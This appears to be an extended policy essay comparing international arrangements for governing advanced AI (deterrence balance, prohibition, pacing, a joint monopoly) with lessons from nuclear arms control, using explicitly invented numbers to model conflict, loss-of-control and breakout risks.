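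In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert would triple their forecast of catastrophe if Russia and the United States fought each other, but would not change it if missile submarines became easier to detect. The submarine result is surprising, since hidden submarines are central to first-strike stability. These are opinions, but they suggest that avoiding confrontations matters more than fine adjustments to the balance of forces. The experts also thought that six safety policies together, including a secure communications network for leaders, would halve the risk. Halving a constant hazard roughly doubles the expected time until a catastrophe, but preventing one indefinitely would require further reductions.

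### Conflict and loss of control

An AI balance could end in catastrophe through conflict between the rivals or through loss of control. If these two catastrophes are independent and have yearly chances *c* and *l* respectively, the chance of avoiding both for a year is (1 − *c*)(1 − *l*). For small risks, this is close to 1 − (*c* + *l*).

A successful balance mainly reduces the conflict hazard, *c*, but the hazard from loss of control, *l*, may rise as AI systems become more capable. In the invented example below, *c* halves every decade and *l* doubles.

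| Decade (invented numbers) | Conflict, per year | Loss of control, per year | Total, per year | Survival to the end of the decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 0.10% | 1.10% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.50% | 0.20% | 0.70% | 83% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.40% | 0.65% | 78% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 0.80% | 0.93% | 71% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 1.60% | 1.66% | 60% |
| 6 | 0.03% | 3.20% | 3.23% | 43% |

The total risk falls during the first three decades, and diplomats judging by the declining number of crises would call the arrangement a success. By the fifth decade, the arrangement is more dangerous than when it began, and almost all the danger comes from something the balance was not meant to control.

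It is an assumption that the risk of losing control of AI will rise. Safety research might improve quickly enough to make the systems less dangerous even as they become more capable. Pachocki expects current methods of checking AI to work less well on stronger models, which supports the assumption, but nobody has measured the yearly risk.

AI systems already speed up AI research, so the capability that a balance was built around could change considerably while the agreement stayed the same. Nuclear arsenals had this problem to a lesser degree. Engineers made missiles more accurate, which raised the danger of a first strike, but warheads don't improve themselves or help design their successors. Negotiators could spend years on a treaty, and the weapons would still be of roughly the same kind when they finished.

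The two hazards also depend on time differently. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish state risk, which comes from remaining in a dangerous condition, from transition risk, which comes from taking a dangerous step. A nuclear standoff is mostly a state risk, so its danger accumulates with every year it lasts. Loss of control looks more like a transition risk if each more capable system is a new experiment that could go wrong. Spacing those experiments further apart would not by itself make them safer. A slowdown would then help only if researchers used the extra time to make the next experiment safer, or if governments stopped before the most dangerous ones.

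An AI balance would have both kinds of risk, since rivals would remain in a standoff while they kept taking new steps. MAIM has an advantage over a balance that ignores how the systems are made, because Hendrycks and Khoja would aim its most serious threats at an intelligence recursion. If the threats worked, they would block what may be the most dangerous route to loss of control. They would do less about ordinary improvements that continued year after year below the red line.

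Even the conflict hazard might not fall much, because it depends on disputes that no AI agreement would settle. The surveyed experts gave a 25 percent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and the median expert thought this would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) describes a war game about such a conflict that two American research institutions ran 15 times. Three of the runs ended in a large-scale nuclear exchange. A war game is not a forecast, but this one involved the United States and China, which would also be the main parties to an AI balance.

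### Would an AI balance become entrenched?

A rising hazard would matter less if governments that noticed it could easily abandon the balance. But the history of nuclear arms control suggests several ways they might become attached to the balance.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped make five countries' nuclear arsenals seem normal by giving those countries a special status. An AI agreement would also need to identify the leading developers, at least so that inspectors knew where to go. The White House has already named six companies that will hire outside auditors. This is weak evidence of entrenchment, because a duty to hire auditors doesn't give a company the right to build superintelligence. AI companies also rise and fall quickly, whereas the treaty's list of nuclear-weapon states is fixed.

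Governments may become more attached to their status than companies do. Lewis-Jones argues that nuclear weapons have become part of how the nuclear powers see themselves, and that disarmament threatens this identity even where it would make them physically safer. A country that had spent twenty years calling itself an AI superpower might feel the same way about giving up its AI. This is only an analogy, and Lewis-Jones's claim is hard to test because the nuclear powers also have military reasons for keeping their weapons.

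Concessions made to win political support can also entrench the risk. The Obama administration promised money for nuclear weapons factories to win votes for New START, and supporters of an AI treaty might likewise have to offer subsidies for chips and data centers. No legislature has yet voted on such a treaty, so the nuclear case is the only evidence. The effect could be worse for AI, because the nuclear money was largely for maintaining existing warheads, while more computing power would help developers build stronger systems. Such concessions could reduce the risk of conflict but increase the risk of losing control of AI.

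The argument from economic dependence relies less on historical precedent. Few people outside the armed forces and their suppliers lose income when a government retires a warhead, but AI is useful in most industries. Hendrycks and colleagues report that investment in AI training had doubled every year for almost a decade, and they expect a country's stock of AI chips to become a main source of its economic power. It would be extremely hard to take AI away from businesses that had reorganized their work around it.

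But people can depend on existing AI systems without depending on ever more capable ones. MIRI's treaty would leave today's chatbots running, so most users would lose only future improvements. Investors who had paid for data centers in the hope of selling those improvements would lose much more. Economic dependence is therefore likely to make removing AI nearly impossible, but capping its capabilities only difficult.

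Public pressure might also fade, as it did after the 1963 test ban. A hotline and a few well-publicized audits could reassure people about AI in the same way. This is still a guess, and there is reason to doubt that public fear would have ended the balance anyway. Polls cited by Williams and colleagues found that the share of American adults who thought nuclear war likely within ten years rose from 34 percent in February 2022 to 67 percent two years later, but governments did not respond by disarming.

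A small disaster might have more effect than a poll, but few nuclear forecasters expected one to reduce the risk. When Williams and colleagues asked participants how an accidental nuclear explosion would change their forecast of a later catastrophe, about half of the experts and 60 percent of the superforecasters said it would raise it. About 15 percent of participants said it would lower it, and some of them explained that the accident could be a wake-up call.

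### National security and the survival of humanity

The political scientist Nathan Sears had a more general explanation for why governments settle for a dangerous balance. In his doctoral dissertation, which he had just completed when he died in 2023, he asked why states so often fail to take extraordinary action against threats to all of humanity. He drew on securitization theory, which studies how leaders turn an issue into a matter of survival that justifies exceptional measures. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the dissertation's abstract.

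Leaders can describe a shared threat as a danger to humanity, which calls for cooperation and restraint, or as a danger to the nation, usually from a rival, which makes the new technology something the nation must have first. Sears argued that great powers fail to protect humanity when the national description prevails and they fear the rival more than the shared threat. Three things influence which description prevails: how stable the distribution of power is, which domestic groups have influence and what they want, and what leaders believe about the threat.

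He studied the attempts to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. The failure of the Baruch Plan supports his argument well, because mutual suspicion outweighed the shared danger. The Biological Weapons Convention supports it less, because rivals agreed to the ban, although the Soviet Union then built a secret weapons program.

*Against Aschenbrenner* applies the theory to Leopold Aschenbrenner, co-author of the paper on hazard rates, and criticizes him for presenting AI as a matter of national security. It reports that in Sears's examples this framing often made the problem worse. Hendrycks and colleagues are open to the same criticism, because they recommend viewing AI through a "national security lens".

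They have a reasonable answer, since even a government that cared only about its own citizens would want to stop a rival from losing control of its AI. Lewis-Jones, who builds on Sears's work, also thinks governments will protect humanity only if they come to see its survival as a national interest. The ABM and INF treaties show that rivals thinking in national terms can make useful agreements.

It is also hard to tell whether the national story causes rivalry or merely describes it, because the theory is based on only three cases, all involving great powers that had real reasons to fear one another. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, offer a different explanation, that policymakers treat threats to humanity as permanent features of the world. Former defense secretary James Schlesinger fits this description, since Hellman quotes him as saying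 that the United States would need nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity".

For an AI balance, the danger in the national story is probably its emphasis. Officials who watch their rivals closely will notice every change in *c*, but they may be slower to notice a change in *l*, especially when reporting it would mean admitting that their own country's systems were unsafe.

### The case for buying time

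Defenders of a balance can accept much of this argument and still prefer a balance to the available alternatives. No government is ready to join a permanent ban, and a race without rules would be more dangerous from the first day. If a balance gave researchers ten more years, it might prevent a catastrophe.

Suppose that superintelligence built today would have a 30 percent chance of escaping control, and that ten years of safety research would cut this to 10 percent. Suppose also that the standoff carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. Waiting ten years and then building it would carry a total risk of about 19 percent, compared with 30 percent for building it now. If the same research took 50 years, the total would be about 46 percent. Waiting lowers the total risk only if the research takes less than about 25 years. These numbers are invented, but whatever the true ones are,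 the value of a balance depends on how soon it can end.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage gives governments a reason to accept inspections. If so, a balance could also make later agreements possible, and the agreed limits could become more precise as inspectors learned what they could check.

Nuclear history gives this argument some support, because the experience of SALT helped make START possible. But START came 22 years after the SALT talks began. If the risk is 1 percent a year, the total risk over 22 years is about 20 percent.

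Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model gives another reason for hope. As people become richer, they can afford to give up more consumption for safety, and they have more to lose. The hazard in the model can therefore rise and later fall, even though new technology keeps adding dangers. If AI makes countries much wealthier, governments might spend far more on controlling it. This depends on reasonably good policy, which is harder to achieve in a close rivalry.

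The researchers generally expect faster technological progress to improve long-run survival, but they also describe a case in which it does the opposite. Safety improves at its own pace while dangerous capabilities speed up. To put numbers on this, let the hazard start at 1 percent and be proportional to

*A* / (1 + *t*)²

where *A* is the level of capability and *t* is the time in years. If capability grows tenfold in a century, following the square root of 1 + *t*, the long-run chance of survival is 98 percent. If it grows about a thousandfold, following (1 + *t*)^1.5, the chance is 83 percent after 100 years, 54 percent after 1,000, and zero in the long run. In both cases the hazard falls every year. In the fast case it just does not fall quickly enough.

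More time helps when safety improves faster than capability. If rivals agreed not to attack each other but kept improving their systems at full speed, safety researchers would have more years to work on a problem that was getting harder. This is the best argument for a balance that includes pacing, and a serious objection to a balance without it.

### How a balance could be temporary

Governments that want a transition would have to decide in advance what comes after the balance. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will lead to "a more verifiably stable deterrence regime". Such a regime could be much safer, but it would still be deterrence. The danger would end only with a trustworthy method for building superintelligence or an enforceable agreement not to build it.

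The agreement would also need a deadline for the next step, which Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lacks, and a consequence for missing it. Letting the whole agreement expire would be dangerous because the inspections would end too. It would be better if only the permission to build more capable systems expired. Members would then keep the inspections and their existing AI, but no one could go further until they had met the agreed safety conditions. A government that wanted more capable systems would therefore have a reason to help meet those conditions.

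Nobody can measure the total hazard directly, so the conditions would have to rely on things inspectors can observe. These observations should cover both kinds of danger. Fewer military crises should not count as evidence that developers can control their systems, and the tests for control would have to become stricter as AI improved. Finke's work on relaxation conditions shows how hard such tests are to write.

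Temporary arrangements would need replacing as well. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with a "better-than-nothing interim standard" for trusted chips and then develop a permanent one. If money and attention ran out after the first stage, countries might rely for decades on locks designed to last a few years. Agreeing at the start on a budget for the replacement would reduce that risk. Any concessions needed to win political support could also favor inspections and safety research over more computing power.

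Meanwhile, governments would have to keep the conflict hazard low. The median nuclear expert thought that a secure crisis network linking all the nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 25 percent, but gave only a 15 percent chance that governments would set one up. If governments are slow to adopt a measure that doesn't require them to give up weapons, they will be even slower to accept a deadline on AI.

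Neither superpower ever agreed to a timetable for giving up its nuclear weapons. An AI timetable would be easier in one respect, because it could stop governments from building superintelligence before any of them relied on it, but that advantage lasts only until somebody builds it.

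## What happens when each arrangement breaks down

A prohibition removes the yearly danger of a standoff only while it holds. Governments can destroy weapons or stop training AI systems, but the knowledge of how to start again remains. The best argument against a prohibition is that a race that begins in a crisis, after the ban fails, may be more dangerous than the standoff the ban replaced.

### Schelling's rearmament race

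Thomas Schelling examined this problem for nuclear weapons in a 1962 article, "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament". He returned to it in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009), after Kissinger, Shultz and others had revived the goal of abolition. He complained that hardly any of the new proposals discussed why a world with no nuclear weapons would be safer than a world with some.

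No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, yet the United States invented, built and used them before World War II ended. In a disarmed world, a government at war would not need to invent them. Schelling therefore thought the useful question was how many weapons a country could make and how soon. The United States took about five years to make its first two. He guessed that India, which had already built some, might need a few weeks or less.

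Inspectors could not rule out that a government was secretly keeping weapons material. Schelling remarked that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and that only a whistleblower was likely to reveal it. He expected responsible governments to keep some material in reserve, since each would have to assume that the others were doing the same.

If war then looked likely, every former nuclear power would hurry to rebuild. The first to finish could bomb its enemy's laboratories and plants while making more weapons, or threaten to attack unless the enemy let inspectors dismantle those facilities. Each government would call this self-defense. Schelling concluded that this would be "a nervous world," in which governments, knowing all this in advance, would keep rebuilding plans and target lists ready at all times.

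The danger resembles that of missiles in vulnerable silos, except that the targets are factories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries each need 60 days to make a first weapon and five days for each one after that. If one starts 20 days before the other notices and responds, it will have four weapons before its rival finishes one. Four weapons could end the rival's effort if it is rebuilding at three known sites, but not if it is rebuilding at 20 scattered ones, and then the country that cheated would soon face retaliation. A disarmed world could therefore be fairly stable if each country's ability to rearm could survive an attack.

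Schelling saw some hope that former nuclear powers might make clear they would respond to any rearmament by rearming themselves. In a crisis, he thought, they might even negotiate a "rearmament agreement" under which all sides built small deterrent forces while inspectors watched.

### What advocates of disarmament reply

Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that Schelling overrated a handful of bombs because destroying cities does not win wars. Sherman burned Atlanta and the Union captured Richmond, but the American Civil War ended only when the Confederate armies faced certain defeat. Bollfrass also thought that only the United States and Russia could hide enough nuclear material to matter, and that they would disarm only after improving their relations and arranging a swift conventional response to violations. Each would therefore be slower to suspect the other.

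Much of this reply describes the world on the day the treaty takes effect. Relations can worsen later, as they did between Washington and Moscow after the 1990s, and new leaders may not share their predecessors' view of what bombs can do. Schelling wondered what would happen if a political party somewhere campaigned to abandon the treaty.

Jonathan Schell, who advocated abolishing nuclear weapons, accepted that countries could never fully lose their capacity to rearm. In *The Power of Abolition*, he wanted governments to keep taking steps "below zero" after the last warhead was gone, to strengthen the new order. He also conceded that if a country like Russia broke the agreement, the United States could do nothing to stop it except rearm. According to a critical review in The New York Review of Books, Schell expected the agreement to hold because each nation would know that a breakdown was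 "to no one's advantage". McFarlane (1984), reviewing Schell's book *The Abolition*, objected that such a plan still relied on deterrence.

Schell and Schelling agreed that a disarmed world would depend on the threat of rearmament, but disagreed about whether that threat would calm a crisis or make it worse. The example with the factories suggests that either could be right, depending on how large a head start a cheat could get and how much damage its first few weapons could do.

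Schelling's comparison also favored the armed world by describing it at a quiet time. In 2009 he saw no sign of an arms race among the existing nuclear powers, but there are signs of one now. Armed countries are not calm in a crisis, either. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's ideas, recounts a memo he sent President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961. It recommended planning to use a few nuclear weapons, if necessary, to show resolve rather than to win a battle. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, saw the danger of escalation: "If 3 used, they might use 6; then you hit them with 12". A fair comparison would set a crisis in a disarmed world against a crisis like Berlin.

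### Restarting AI after a halt

After a halt to AI development, thousands of researchers would still remember how to train frontier models, and many of the chips would still exist. This could lead to a crisis like the one Schelling described for nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a rival's secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

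The collapse of an AI prohibition would be worse in some ways than the collapse of nuclear disarmament. Bollfrass could argue that a few bombs would not decide a war, but a country that alone controlled a superintelligence might keep extending its lead. Schelling expected intelligence agencies in a disarmed world to make finding an enemy's rebuilding sites their highest priority, whereas a treaty that gathered chips into declared buildings would already have revealed where to strike. A rearmament agreement might leave two small nuclear arsenals that deter each other, but it has no safe equivalent in AI, because a second superintelligence project would add another chance to lose control.

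If leaders believed that nobody could control a superintelligence, they would have less reason to race, as they would under MAIM. Schell's claim that a breakdown benefits no one would also be more convincing than it was for warheads. But the ban would then depend on leaders keeping that belief in a crisis, when each government would be tempted to think that its own engineers could control one.

### What builds up during a halt

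A project that broke the ban could also move faster than anyone does today, because the number of chips and the efficiency of algorithms can both keep growing while large training runs are illegal, and their effects multiply. AI researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang.

The table gives illustrative figures for how much it could grow in a five-year halt. They assume that the number of chips doubles every year unless the treaty freezes it, and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year unless research limits hold the yearly gain to 10 percent. The threefold gain is the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use.

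| What the treaty limits | Growth in chips | Growth in efficiency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs only | 32 times | 243 times | about 7,800 times |
| Training runs and the number of chips | None | 243 times | 243 times |
| Training runs and research | 32 times | 1.6 times | about 52 times |
| All three | None | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |

After a halt is breached, a single training run could use several years of technical gains at once. The resulting system might be far beyond anything safety researchers had examined. Without a halt, developers would have used those gains as they arrived, and testers could have studied each new generation of models.

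MIRI's draft treaty is closest to the third row. It restricts research but lets companies keep buying chips for monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this leaves too little time to stop a country that defies the treaty. If governments instead dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version because it preserves today's AI services and is easier to accept politically, and they are optimistic that inspections and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

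The first row is probably exaggerated. Companies that could not train larger models would have less reason to buy as many chips, and researchers without large training runs would find it harder to discover which algorithms work at scale. Safety research would also continue during the halt. A breach in the tenth year of the halt might therefore be less dangerous than an unrestricted race today, provided the violator used what safety researchers had learned.

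### How fast a breakout could be

Finke estimates how much warning the members of a treaty would have if an outsider tried to catch up. In his scenario, a country that never signed has obtained enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and is starting to build a data center for them. The fastest a frontier data center has been built so far is about four months. The fastest planned build for a gigawatt-scale center, which uses as much power as a large city, is 12 months.

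The four months' notice his plan requires for withdrawal matches the fastest construction time. Nearly three-quarters of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites require longer notice. He would include no right to withdraw if every country able to build frontier AI had signed.

Constructing the building alone takes four months. The training run comes afterwards, and turning the resulting model into a superintelligence, if that is possible, could take much longer. Finke also warns that construction could become faster, particularly if the treaty restricted smaller data centers.

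A member with chips already running in a declared data center could break the agreement without building anything. At the rate implied by MIRI's figures, 100,000 H100s could carry out a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft's cap, in about 12 days. The owner would first have to expel the inspectors and perhaps replace cables kept slow on purpose. Other governments would notice the expulsion but might have only weeks to respond.

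A notice period also helps only if the departing country respects it. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, changed its mind before the notice ran out, and withdrew for good in 2003. Many members still do not recognize the withdrawal, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons.

### How the alternatives fail

A balance leaves hardly any breakout time because the rivals are already training frontier systems. One likely failure is mistaken sabotage. If the victim doesn't retaliate, it can rebuild and the balance can recover. The balance may not recover if one side pulls ahead unnoticed, since the others could lose the ability to stop that side.

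A balance can also fail because one side uses it to apply pressure, for example through the mild warning sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. Nitze's objection also applies here, because the rival may respond with a somewhat larger attack instead of backing down.

An international monopoly would fail if a member seized the laboratory or the staff lost control of a system. Finke notes that a global project could become powerful compared with any single member state. A government that captured it would face rivals that had gone years without their own frontier laboratories, so its lead could be larger than any company's today. An internal error would be just as hard to correct from outside.

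Pacing is most likely to fail through quiet defection. Suppose two countries agree to advance at half their normal speed, or half a step a month, and one secretly manages 0.6 steps. The monthly difference is small enough to look like luck, but after two years the defector is 2.4 steps ahead, or almost five months of progress at the agreed speed. When the other country found out, it would probably speed up too. Both would still be near the frontier with little unused capacity built up, so the renewed race would begin less abruptly than one after a long halt, though pacing would also have gained them less time.

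| Arrangement | Likely failure | When others would notice | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | A dash for superintelligence | At once if open, perhaps too late if secret | Stored-up chips and algorithms allow a sudden jump |
| Balance | Mistaken sabotage, or one side pulls ahead | At once for a major attack, perhaps too late for a lead | The balance recovers from a limited attack but may not survive a large lead |
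| International monopoly | Seizure or an internal error | Quickly for a seizure, perhaps too late for an error | No one outside has a comparable system |
| Pacing | One party goes faster than agreed | After months or years | The race resumes with everyone near the frontier |

### A comparison with invented numbers

The yearly risk of disaster under a ban is the chance that someone breaks it multiplied by the chance that the breach causes a disaster. If a ban has a 3 percent chance of being broken each year, and a breach has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, the yearly risk is 0.03 × 0.2, or 0.6 percent. This assumes that governments restore the ban after any breach that doesn't end in disaster. The risk in this example is lower than that of a balance with a 1 percent chance of disaster each year.

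| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Yearly risk of disaster | Chance of avoiding disaster for 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, with a 20% chance of disaster after a breach | 0.6% | 74% |
| Balance | 1% | 61% |
| Ban, with a 50% chance of disaster after a breach | 1.5% | 47% |

The ban is safer than the balance in the first case and more dangerous in the last. It becomes the more dangerous of the two when the chance that a breach ends in disaster passes one in three. An overhang of accumulating chips could raise the chance that far. If it began at 20 percent and rose by two percentage points a year, it would pass one in three after about seven years. Safety research could lower the chance instead. Better inspections would help in either case by making breaches less likely. If the yearly chance of a breach were only 1 percent, the yearly risk of disaster would be 0.5 percent even if half of all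 breaches ended in disaster.

The assumption that governments restore the ban matters just as much. If the chance of a breach is 3 percent a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 78 percent. Suppose that the first breach ends the ban permanently and has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the balance then follows, the chance of avoiding disaster for 50 years is 68 percent, which is better than having the balance from the start. If an unrestricted race with a 5 percent yearly risk follows, the chance is 39 percent. The ban does better than the balance only if the yearly risk after it ends is below about 1.6 percent.

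Schelling's argument is therefore strongest against a ban with no plan for its failure. Governments could agree in advance that, after a breach, they would shut down the violator's data centers and keep their own training runs under inspection. This promise would be hard to keep in a crisis, but without it each government would have to expect the others to race.

### Which of these numbers have estimates

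Finke's construction time is the best-supported figure because it comes from a real data center. It measures how quickly a breakout could begin, not how likely one is.

The previous section's estimates of the yearly risk of a balance range from about 0.05 to 1 percent, but they concern nuclear war and leave out loss of control of AI.

Scher and colleagues quote estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe from Amodei (10 to 25 percent) and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher (20 percent, in 2023). The invented 20 percent is close to these estimates, but Amodei and Bengio were judging the future of AI in general. A violator working in haste, with several years of stored-up gains, could face a much higher chance of catastrophe.

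The history of treaties gives only a crude idea of how likely a breach is. Finke describes how several agreements ended but does not estimate odds from them. The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years before one of its two parties left, which would suggest a rate of about 3 percent a year, but a single case cannot establish a rate. The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention for years before other governments could prove it, so a count of known breaches is likely to be too low.
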